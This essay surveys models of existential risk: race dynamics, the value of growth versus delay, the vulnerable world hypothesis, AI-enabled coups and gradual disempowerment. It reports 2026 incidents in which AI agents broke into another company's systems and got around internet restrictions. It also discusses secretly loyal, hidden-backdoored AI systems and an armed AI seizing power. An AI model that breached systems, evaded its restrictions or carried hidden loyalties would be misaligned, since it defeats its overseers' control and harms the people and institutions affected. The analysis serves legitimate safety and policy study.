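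*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) builds this last point into a model of AI development. The model covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, running an AI system creates risk every month, and each gain in capability creates further risk, however fast it comes. A laboratory that merely slows down makes the same gains over more months, which increases the first kind of risk and leaves the second unchanged. Slowing down helps only if the laboratory uses the time to learn how to make its systems safe.

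Gan takes his inputs from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its worked example, there is a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI if development runs at full speed for 18 months. Gan asks whether a regulator could cap the risk at about 1% a month without delaying any milestone by more than a year. By the end, safety research would have to halve the monthly risk almost six times. At his central estimate of its productivity, this would take just over 17 months, even with all the laboratory's computing power. The deadline is 30 months, so no policy could meet both limits if safety research were less than 57% as productive as he estimates.

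One of Gan's policies is to do only safety research at first and then follow the original schedule after a delay. Computing power quadruples every year in the model, so a laboratory that starts a year late can keep to the schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and it can spend much of the rest on safety. This reduces the risk to 8%, even at the lowest productivity for which the policy works, but customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

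That is a strong case for delay if the inputs are right. But nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and the model includes rival developers only as the one-year deadline.

### A model in which growth pays for safety

The most developed argument for speed comes from Philip Trammell, an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who now runs an investment firm. In the latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they criticise earlier models for assuming that a world without new technology would be perfectly safe. They argue that if risky technologies already exist, progress can lower risk by bringing solutions sooner and by making people rich enough to pay for safety. They conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises existential risk is typically positive and "may easily be high".

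In the draft of December 2024, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set out the mathematics. Let $A_t$ be the level of technology at time $t$, which is also the most that people could consume. They actually consume a share $x_t$ of it, so $C_t = A_tx_t$, and give up the rest for safety. Giving something up can mean paying for pandemic detection, or banning a profitable but dangerous process. The hazard rate, which is the risk of existential catastrophe per unit of time, is

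$$\delta_t = \bar{\delta}A_t^{\alpha}x_t^{\beta}, \qquad \beta > \alpha > 0, \quad \beta > 1.$$

A 1% improvement in technology raises the hazard by about $\alpha$ per cent if the consumed share stays the same. A 1% cut in that share lowers the hazard by about $\beta$ per cent. The constant $\bar{\delta}$ sets the overall level of risk.

The probability that humanity never suffers such a catastrophe is

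$$S_\infty = e^{-\int_0^\infty \delta_t\,dt}.$$

As with Ord's existential security, the hazard has to shrink fast enough that the area under the hazard curve is finite. If the hazard falls only in proportion to $1/t$, the area is infinite and catastrophe is eventually certain.

A planner chooses how much to give up for safety at each moment. The planner may discount the future heavily and needn't be a longtermist. What matters more is a number $\gamma$, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Once the planner has begun to give anything up, the benefit of consuming 1% more must equal the harm from the extra risk. This gives

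$$C_t^{1-\gamma} = \beta\delta_tv_t, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta_t = \frac{C_t^{1-\gamma}}{\beta v_t},$$

where $v_t$ is the value that the planner places on civilisation's future.

If $\gamma$ is above 1, the numerator shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, while $v_t$ approaches a ceiling. The hazard then falls exponentially in the long run, which is fast enough for survival to have a positive probability. If $\gamma$ is exactly 1, the hazard falls only like $1/t$, and if $\gamma$ is below 1, it settles at a constant positive level. In both of these cases, the probability of long-run survival in the model is zero. The paper cites several economists whose evidence supports a value above 1.

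The hazard can rise before it falls because safety is a luxury in this model. While people are poor, they value extra consumption highly and the future less, so the planner gives up no consumption for safety and risk grows with technology. Later, the planner starts to give up consumption and the hazard falls. Economists call this kind of curve a Kuznets curve and have drawn similar ones for pollution. The model gives an economic reason to believe the time-of-perils hypothesis, that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there.

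However, the paper's simulation gives little support to the word "soon". It assumes $\gamma = 1.5$, technology growth of 2% a year and a present hazard of 0.1% a year. Humanity then has about a 65% chance of surviving from now on. The hazard peaks in about 25 years, but more than 90% of the remaining risk comes after the peak. With these inputs, the formula for the long-run decline gives a rate of only 0.4% a year, so the hazard halves about every 170 years.

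Speed also makes only a small difference in the simulation. Advancing technology by ten years today would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, while cutting the hazard by a tenth at every future date would raise it by about three points. So even in a model that favours growth, someone choosing between general progress and a fairly modest improvement in safety should often choose safety.

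### Whether safety spending lowers risk fast enough

The model requires $\beta$ to be greater than $\alpha$. If technology doubles while people keep their old level of consumption and put everything extra into safety, the hazard changes by a factor of $2^{\alpha-\beta}$. With the simulation's values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, it halves. If $\alpha$ were 2 and $\beta$ were 1.5, it would rise by 41% despite the extra spending on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that if safety can never keep up, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero, so the speed of growth would not affect the outcome. This explains why they make the assumption, but it isn't evidence that the assumption is true.

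There is better evidence that richer societies *want* more safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that health care takes a much larger share of spending than before, and that research on alternative energy has risen sharply. But health spending mostly protects the people who pay for it. A country that pays to prevent human extinction gets only a small part of the benefit, so it has a reason to let other countries pay instead. And neither trend shows how much each extra dollar reduces existential risk.

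Carl Shulman raised a related objection in the discussion of an earlier version of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. Countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and getting richer doesn't remove that fear. If so, a wealthy world with hostile great powers might spend its extra money on the arms race. This seems to me the most serious problem with the growth argument, because the paper's model has a single planner rather than many governments.

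The wealth effect also depends on how one values consumption. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a model of how an AI laboratory should divide its computing power, gives each unit of service to customers the same weight at every date, however much they already have, so growth no longer makes safety relatively more valuable. The shape of the hazard function is also uncertain. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) tries more cautious versions, including one in which exponential growth in consumption raises the hazard by only a constant amount each year, and still finds serious risk.

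Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample to their conclusion, in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule and only dangerous technology speeds up. The hazard is $A_tx_t$, where $A_t = (1+t)^k$ grows with dangerous technology and $x_t = (1+t)^{-2}$ falls as safety measures improve. If $k = 0.5$, the area under the hazard curve is 2 and the chance of survival is $e^{-2}$, or about 14%. If faster progress raises $k$ to 1.5, the area becomes infinite and the chance of survival is zero. The general argument for speed therefore fails when progress speeds up dangerous technology but not safety measures, which is the case that worried Bostrom.

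Transition risk weakens the argument further. Suppose the hazard per unit of time is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power $\zeta$. Doubling the speed halves the time spent on each stretch of technology, so the risk from that stretch is multiplied by $2^{\zeta-1}$. At $\zeta = 1$, speed has no effect on this risk, as when each invention carries a fixed risk, as in Bostrom's urn of inventions. At $\zeta = 2$, doubling the speed doubles the risk.

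A good planner would respond to the higher risk with more safety measures, and in the model this response strengthens the case for speed. But the model favors speed by assuming that one sacrifice for safety protects against every experiment under way at the time. This is realistic for wastewater monitoring, which can detect an outbreak from any laboratory, but not, as the paper acknowledges, for safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy for itself.

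2PM's *On “Existential Risk and Growth”* (2026), a business newsletter's commentary on the latest version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, concludes that slowing down doesn't reduce long-term risk and that speed is the only way to cut exposure. The paper doesn't support this. In a passage that 2PM quotes, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that transition risk can make the safest growth rate finite, though still above zero, so the safest rate may be lower than the present one. They also say that they aren't arguing against regulating risky technologies, since stricter regulation is one of the main ways growth brings safety in their model.

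### Racing between developers

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) replace the single planner with several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and $\mu$. Each team chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1, and its score is its skill minus $s$. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works safely with probability $s$ and causes a disaster otherwise.

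A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is enmity. At $e = 1$, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the $n$ teams knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it. But the team wins with probability $1/n$ anyway, and in that case the cut adds $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

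$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

up to a maximum of 1. Safety therefore falls as enmity or the number of teams rises. It improves when skill matters more, because cutting corners then gains a team less.

The paper also gives formulas for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. With $\mu = 1$, the three formulas give these risks of disaster:

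| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's skill known | Own skill known | Everyone's skill known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the race is more dangerous when the teams know more about their skills. When everyone's skill is public, the leader sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by enmity, so it takes large risks when the race is close. These percentages aren't forecasts, because the model assumes that the race has only one winner, the teams choose their safety level once, and no government intervenes. Still, the model gives good reason to think that enmity between developers is a risk factor in Ord's sense, and that talks between rival countries have value apart from preventing war.

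Reducing the number of teams or their resources is a less reliable remedy. More teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking desperate risks. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner but can raise or lower the risk of disaster. According to *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, spreading better safety techniques won't always reduce existential risk either, because selfish developers may accept large gambles.

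### Developers' pauses in 2026

The AI company Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts similar behavior in a race where everyone can see who is ahead, because the leader's caution depends on its lead.

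Events later in the year fit the model less well. In July, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says it paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI paused training again after an agent got around internet restrictions, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

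Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. In Gan's summary, Amodei argues that slower gains in capability could allow a year or two for safety research and testing. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace itself, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that a general slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

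Developers can evidently pause for a few weeks without waiting for their rivals to do the same. But the known pauses were short or partial, and they followed visible accidents. A developer that paused for a year would lose far more of its lead, and a transition risk might come without warning. The year's events are therefore better evidence that companies respond to incidents than that they would accept a long delay to prevent one.

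### Prediction, bundling and the cost of delay

People can follow Bostrom's advice only if they know in advance which technologies are protective and which are dangerous, and this is often hard to tell. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that trusts its shield may be more willing to attack. Software that finds security flaws helps whoever uses it first. Sandbrink and colleagues reply that people can sometimes foresee a technology's effects and sometimes change its timing. Their example of clean energy supports this, but governments already knew a lot about the harm from fossil fuels when they began to subsidise the alternatives. Nobody knows as much about the unnamed future weapons in Clare's model.

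The same advance can also bring both protection and danger. Research on how viruses escape the immune system can help someone design a vaccine or a weapon, and a more capable AI can speed up safety research along with everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic model takes the extreme case, in which all technologies advance together along one path and people can change only the pace. They don't think the world is really like that, and write that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well do more against pandemics than speeding or slowing all research. Order therefore matters more in fields where people can more easily separate protective technologies from dangerous ones.

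Delaying a technology can also lead to something worse in the meantime. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, an online essay, gives the example of the movement against nuclear power. Its supporters weren't campaigning for coal, but demand for energy kept growing, so people burned more coal while nuclear power was delayed. The essay treats the choice between delay and progress as one between two sets of risks, either of which could be larger.

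Bostrom's recent work puts much more weight on the harms of delay than his earlier writing did. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The condition is ordinary ageing and disease, which a superintelligence might cure. He finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting for the sake of people alive today. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to move quickly towards the capability and then pause briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

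This conclusion depends on whose interests count. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. For someone who cares only about existing people and expects superintelligence to end such deaths, they work like a state risk of 0.75% a year. Adding this to the 0.1% in the earlier example cuts the best delay from 28 years to zero. Delay doesn't harm future generations in the same way, but they would never exist if humanity went extinct.

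In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom leaves the question of how to minimise existential risk for later work. He said in the discussion below the paper that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is the correct view.

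## The view that government and the distribution of power decide

Speeding up protective technologies can't help much against a weapon that no technology can stop. Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that far more effective policing within countries and much stronger authority above them could protect people in that case. His critics think that so much authority would be one of the greatest dangers humanity could face. Both sides believe that the long-run future depends heavily on who holds power, but they disagree about whether concentrating it makes that future safer.

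### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has never drawn one, which he puts down to luck rather than careful policy. Humanity also can't put a ball back, because it can't un-invent a technology.

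His main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but nobody knew this in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Suppose instead that anyone could make a bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government could close physics departments or confiscate glass, but sooner or later somebody would leak or rediscover the method. Some people would then use it out of hatred, for extortion or out of curiosity.

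The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is Bostrom's name for a world order with three features, all of which the present world has:

- **Weak preventive policing.** States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible to commit an act that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
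- **Weak global governance.** Countries have no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few people (the "apocalyptic residual") would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is about "devastation", a much lower bar than existential catastrophe. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity. People could still recover from such a disaster, so the hypothesis could be true even if existential risk were low. Bostrom mentions a stricter version about existential catastrophe but doesn't pursue it. Longtermists have more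 reason to consider that version, because accepting a risk of permanent tyranny to prevent a disaster from which humanity would recover looks like a bad trade.

He distinguishes four ways in which a world could be vulnerable.

| Type | Example | How devastation happens | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | A few people with destructive motives use a weapon that is easy to make | Preventive policing in every country |
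| 2a | Safe first strike | Powerful states have strong reasons to attack | Global governance |
| 2b | Worse global warming | Huge numbers of people each do a little harm for private gain | Global governance, so that every state enforces limits |
| 0 | Surprising strangelets | Everyone means well, but a technology has a hidden danger | More caution, provided that others are cautious too |

The more destructive a weapon is, the harder it can be to make and still count as Type-1. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could release a disease that kills billions, one success would be enough to bring down civilisation, and Bostrom thinks this would probably happen within a few years.

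The Cold War could have become an example of Type 2a. Each superpower had submarines that could survive a surprise attack and retaliate, which gave the other a strong reason not to strike first. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, each side would have had reason to attack before the other did.

Type 0 is a matter of bad luck. In 1954, American scientists expected a yield of six megatons from a hydrogen bomb test and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium wouldn't contribute. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, their colleagues had calculated that the explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. Fortunately, that calculation was right. (The strangelets in the table come from a physics experiment that turns the planet into an exotic form of matter, which physicists consider almost impossible.)

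### Why Bostrom turns to policing and global governance

Bostrom thinks neither of the two other ways to stabilise a vulnerable world would work as a general solution. Stopping all invention is hardly realistic, and stopping it permanently would be an existential catastrophe by his definition. He does favour holding back particular technologies, such as laser enrichment of uranium.

Changing people's motives does little to reduce the risk from Type-1 weapons. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. A small calculation shows why. If one person in a million belongs to this group, it has about 8,000 members worldwide. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation, so we can treat the ranges one to ten, ten to a hundred, and so on as equally likely. The chance that 8,000 attackers are enough is then proportional to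 $\log_{10} 8000 \approx 3.9$. For 4,000 attackers the figure is 3.6, so halving their number reduces the risk by only about 8%.

The remaining option is policing. In a scenario Bostrom calls the High-tech Panopticon, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI systems analyse the recordings and alert an officer to anything suspicious. The officer can then question the wearer or send a drone or police unit. This would cost $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world GDP in total. Police could stop someone from making the weapon only if the work took long enough and looked different enough from innocent activity.

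Such a system would do little about Type 2a, because governments with perfect control at home could still attack each other. They might even fight worse wars, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments' ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. A vulnerable world would also need some authority that could stop states from using a black-ball technology, for example by making them dismantle their weapons and accept inspections. The same authority could deal with a country that refused to police its own citizens and so became a refuge for someone planning a pandemic.

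This authority needn't be democratic, or even a world government. Bostrom acknowledges that a superpower able to impose its rules on everyone else in an emergency would be enough for the hypothesis.

He argues that waiting until a black ball appears could be too late, because institutions are slow. Throughout the Cold War both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real danger, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. A worldwide surveillance system would take many years to build, while the warning might come only days or hours before an attack. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He admits that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism", and suggests requiring several independent parties to give permission before the system operates.

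Bostrom's claims are more limited than the plea for a global surveillance state that readers often take them to be. He says that a vulnerable world would need much stronger policing and global governance to be safe from black balls in general, and that this is a reason to want them, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it's false. He doesn't say whether these measures would be good overall, and deliberately says almost nothing about their drawbacks.

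"In general" is an important qualification. In the meantime he recommends much smaller steps, such as background checks in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that people don't need their own machines. If most of the real danger comes from engineered diseases, these measures might remove much of it without requiring anyone to wear a camera.

### Tyranny without an end

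The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that stable totalitarianism, a totalitarian government that lasts indefinitely, is a serious danger in its own right. Totalitarian governments in the twentieth century didn't last long by historical standards. Caplan thinks this was partly because dictators die and their successors may not share their convictions. He also thinks freer and richer countries undermined these governments by showing their subjects, and even their officials, that life could be better. Longer lives for rulers and better surveillance would make succession less of a threat to such governments, and a world government would leave no outside countries for comparison.

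Bostrom concedes much of this. He writes that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a sufficiently harmful ideology captured it, he says, the regime might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live. But he thinks some increase in the risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting, and that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a crisis.

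Clare thought a great war was very unlikely to end in permanent tyranny, but a government that already had worldwide authority and a working Panopticon wouldn't have to win a war to establish one.

### Who defines the risk

Bostrom and Caplan both ask which institutions would be safest. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, ask who gets to answer that question and whose idea of a good future the answer is based on.

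Cremer and Kemp point out that the usual definitions of existential catastrophe depend on what counts as humanity's potential, and that the most influential writers share an unusual view of it. In this view, which they call the techno-utopian approach, a good future has extremely advanced technology and vast numbers of happy "posthuman" beings. On Bostrom's original definition, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, just like extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would agree. The approach also relies on total utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise the total amount of well-being. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted even consequentialism, the broader family of views that includes it.

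Cremer and Kemp think Ord's strategy of making humanity safe first and choosing its future afterwards is circular. Safety includes safety from permanent dystopia, and people can't identify a dystopia without some view of what a good society is. The objection is weaker for extreme cases, since almost everyone would agree that a worldwide slave state is a dystopia. But a world in which everyone wears a freedom tag might seem a dystopia to one person and a reasonable precaution to another, and humanity would have to decide which it is before it could make itself safe.

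Their second worry is the "Stomp Reflex", in which governments respond to a threat by taking extra powers and then keep them. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the danger of nuclear war led it to give the president alone the power to launch its nuclear weapons. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters, in which more people died where the executive used more emergency provisions, even after the researchers allowed for the size and severity of the disaster. The emergency powers may not have caused the extra deaths, because badly prepared governments might both use more of these powers and lose more lives. But the examples show that a threat to survival can weaken democratic checks without making people much safer.

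They make two direct objections to the Panopticon. The first is that there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. This is weaker evidence against a system that films everyone's hands all day, which would be far more intrusive than anything Americans have tried. The second is that the organisations most likely to create the dangers, such as armed forces, huge technology companies and powerful states, often run the surveillance. This objection is much harder to answer, because AI systems and human supervisors might stop an officer from spying on a neighbour but wouldn't stop a government that controls the supervisors.

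Cremer and Kemp are less fair when they call surveillance Bostrom's preferred solution and imply that he rejects stopping particular technologies. He rejects only a halt to all technologies. But his summary for policymakers mentions worldwide real-time surveillance with few of the paper's many reservations, and an aspiring autocrat could easily quote it.

They propose that citizens should deliberate about major risks, for instance in assemblies, and that policies should need the approval of a wide group of ordinary people. They expect diverse groups to make fewer mistakes. They also see democracy as a fail-safe, since voters are unlikely to accept a risk that could kill many of them. They credit democracies with preventing famines and making war less likely.

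The fail-safe works best for disasters that voters expect to suffer themselves, and gives weaker protection to people who will live in a thousand years. A vote also cannot stop the one person in a million who ignores it, so democracy offers an answer to who should decide about surveillance but helps only indirectly to prevent a Type-1 attack.

Cremer and Kemp would often prefer a ban. Their example is a 1976 convention against changing the weather as a weapon of war, which seems to have curtailed further research. Few armies had come to depend on changing the weather, so this ban was probably easier to keep than the one on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union broke.

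### Taking power without many helpers

Democratic control also depends on people's ability to refuse. Someone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to run the country afterwards, and any of them may say no or warn the public. Suppose each helper has a 5% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that nobody refuses is then about 0.6% for a plot that needs 100 helpers and about 60% for one that needs ten.

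Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar think advanced AI could reduce the number. Davidson discussed their paper, *AI-Enabled Coups*, on the AI research podcast AXRP, in the episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay that draws on the paper, lists three dangers. An AI system could be openly loyal to a leader rather than to an institution, as when a president replaces soldiers with machines that obey only the president. The loyalty could also be secret and impossible to detect, for example if someone at an AI company hid it in a system that the army later bought. Finally, a small group could keep exclusive access to the AI systems that are best at strategy, cyber-warfare or weapons development.

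Most of the safeguards that Forethought recommends are ways to restore the possibility of refusal when someone seeks help with a coup. Developers could require AI systems to obey the law and refuse such requests. They could also test the systems for hidden loyalties and limit even senior executives' access. Armed forces could buy AI systems from several suppliers so that one compromised system wouldn't control everything.

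One reason to doubt the argument is that it requires AI systems that are both extremely capable and obedient. Unreliable systems would make a successful human coup less likely, and a plotter would be foolish to depend on them. But an overconfident plotter might try anyway, and giving an AI system weapons while removing the humans who could restrain it would make it much easier for that system to seize power itself.

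Rivals are another reason for doubt, because a small group with a powerful AI system could do much less if other companies and countries had systems nearly as good. This objection is sound as long as nobody is far ahead. A close race makes it harder for one group to seize power, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model it also makes an accident more likely.

### Institutions that no longer need people

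*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future without anyone plotting to take it, even if every AI system did roughly what its owner wanted.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies and states serve people as well as they do. People influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But those institutions also depend on human labour and thought, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because it has always been there. Wages have made up around 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Even the worst regimes in history relied on people, which put some limit on how badly those regimes could treat them.

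If AI replaced most human work, the limit might disappear through a series of ordinary decisions. Companies that insisted on human supervision would lose business to companies that didn't. Less money would go to workers, so consumers' wishes would have less effect on what the economy produces. States funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent their citizens. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, making it harder for citizens to protect their income through either. In the milder version, people would remain comfortable but lose their influence. In the worst, AI systems would outbid them for land and energy, and people would struggle to meet basic needs even as the economy boomed.

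Oil states offer a partial comparison. Saudi Arabia has long depended on oil revenue and holds no national elections. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so income that doesn't come from citizens' work needn't destroy an established democracy. Norway still needs its workers, though, and AI might remove that need.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that the scenario treats technology as though it developed by its own logic and society merely absorbed the effects. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as protest and political conflict. People also respond to what they expect. Just as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank, the expectation of powerful AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives. Jedlička doesn't find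 this especially comforting, since he thinks the upheaval could be among the most consequential disruptions.

Jedlička is right that people rarely accept such losses quietly. But Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it, and answer that they might fail because pressure in one area weakens their defences in the others. Neither paper measures whether the pressure or the resistance would be stronger. Much probably depends on timing, because a strike no longer threatens an employer once machines have taken over the strikers' jobs. People would therefore have to resist while they were still needed. The early reaction that Jedlička describes, driven by what people expect to happen, is the kind most likely to come in time.

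### When stronger central authority would make the future safer

The same increase in central authority could lower the risk from terrorists and arms races but raise the risk from tyrants. Forethought argues that a country or coalition far ahead in AI could slow down at the most dangerous moments without losing its lead, but might also end up as one extremely powerful entity, which makes autocracy more likely. Forethought therefore prefers a leading country in which several companies share power, a coalition of democracies or a fully global project. The earlier example of a world government assumed how much risk it would remove and how much harm it would do, but both depend on facts that people could at least partly find out.

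One is how cheap mass destruction becomes. If one person in a million would use a weapon capable of devastating civilisation, and $N$ people are able to build it, the chance that at least one of them would use it is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^N.$$

With 1,000 capable people the chance is 0.1%, and with a million it is 63%. Specialists may well be less destructive than average, but nobody has good data on this. A thousand specialists need laboratories and suppliers, which governments can monitor without watching anyone else. The case for watching everyone becomes strong only if the number of capable people reaches the millions and there is no good defence. Better vaccines and air filters would weaken that case even if dangerous knowledge spread widely.

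How easily a tyranny can be reversed matters just as much. If a well-run central authority had a 0.5% chance each year of turning into a tyranny, and a tyranny had a 2% chance each year of giving way to a decent government, people would in the long run spend $0.5/(0.5+2)$, or 20%, of the time under tyranny. If new technology cut the chance of escape to 0.02% a year, the share would rise to 96%, even though good governments would be no more likely to turn into tyrannies than before. The collapse of past tyrannies is limited comfort, because technology might remove some of the things that helped to end them, such as rulers' mortality and their need for willing workers.

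Forethought suggests making major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to lapse after 19 years. More recently, the members of Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began with interim agreements and started to negotiate permanent ones five years later. This helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Expiry dates are an easy precaution, but a ruler who controls the army can ignore them, so they work only while somebody else is strong enough to enforce them.

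Whether anyone else would be strong enough to resist a ruler depends on what happens to checks and balances as governments automate. Suppose a ruler must overcome a court, a legislature and an army, each of which has a 10% chance of giving way. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them give way is 0.1%. Now suppose they all use AI systems from one supplier, and there is a 2% chance that someone has secretly made those systems loyal to the ruler. The chance that all three give way is then about 2.1%, which is 21 times as high, even though they are still formally separate institutions. The same problem could defeat Bostrom's idea of a surveillance system that several parties must approve.

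Waiting for better evidence of either danger could be harmful. A technology that could destroy civilization might arrive with only a few days' warning, and people may discover that a government has become impossible to remove only when they try and fail. This uncertainty favours measures that reduce one danger without adding much to the other. Monitoring DNA orders and making armed forces buy AI from several suppliers would do this, unlike making everyone wear a camera.

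## The view that values at moments of lock-in decide

How bad a permanent government would be depends on its goals. The same is true of any arrangement that nobody can later undo, including a democratic one. Some writers therefore think the long-run future depends above all on people's values at moments of lock-in, and on how carefully they think before they choose.

The philosopher William MacAskill, who works at Forethought, makes this case at length in *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays, two of which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse. He argues that humanity could avoid every existential catastrophe and still end up with a small fraction of the value it could have had.

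### Surviving and flourishing

As before, the expected value of the future is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe (here, this century), $S$, times the expected value of a surviving future, $F$, as a fraction of the best feasible one. Removing all existential risk would add $(1-S)F$, while making every surviving future as good as possible would add $S(1-F)$. The gain from better futures is therefore larger than the gain from safety by a factor of

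$$\frac{S(1-F)}{(1-S)F}.$$

MacAskill illustrates this with $S = 80\%$ and $F = 10\%$, which are close to his own views. Perfect safety would then add 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Perfect flourishing would add 72%, or 36 times as much. With $S = 95\%$ and $F = 5\%$, it would add 361 times as much.

The factor is above 1 whenever $S$ is larger than $F$. Someone who accepts Ord's five-in-six chance of survival should therefore think survival is the bigger problem only if they expect survivors to achieve more than 83% of what is possible.

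But these figures compare complete solutions, and nobody has a complete solution to either problem. On MacAskill's numbers, raising $F$ from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as removing all existential risk. That is a reason to work on $F$ only if somebody knows how to raise it. MacAskill calls this objection the strongest argument against his view, and he claims only that work on flourishing and work on survival are of roughly similar priority.

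His estimate of $F$ has also changed a lot. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he put it below 1%. He later raised it to nearly 10% because of some of the arguments in the series, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after further analysis. If $S$ is 80%, raising $F$ from 1% to 10% cuts the factor from 396 to 36. The factor is large in both cases, but an estimate that can change this much without new data is a weak basis for precise comparisons.

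MacAskill also uses Trammell's argument that a world that needs saving from extinction is probably badly coordinated, so its future is likely to be worse than average. Saving it would then be less valuable than the simple formula implies. The argument is most convincing for last-minute rescues and less convincing for measures such as better vaccines, which would also help well-run worlds.

### How a wonderful world could fall short

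MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a future most people would consider close to ideal might achieve very little of what is possible. Their example is a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happy, free lives, war is over and nature flourishes.

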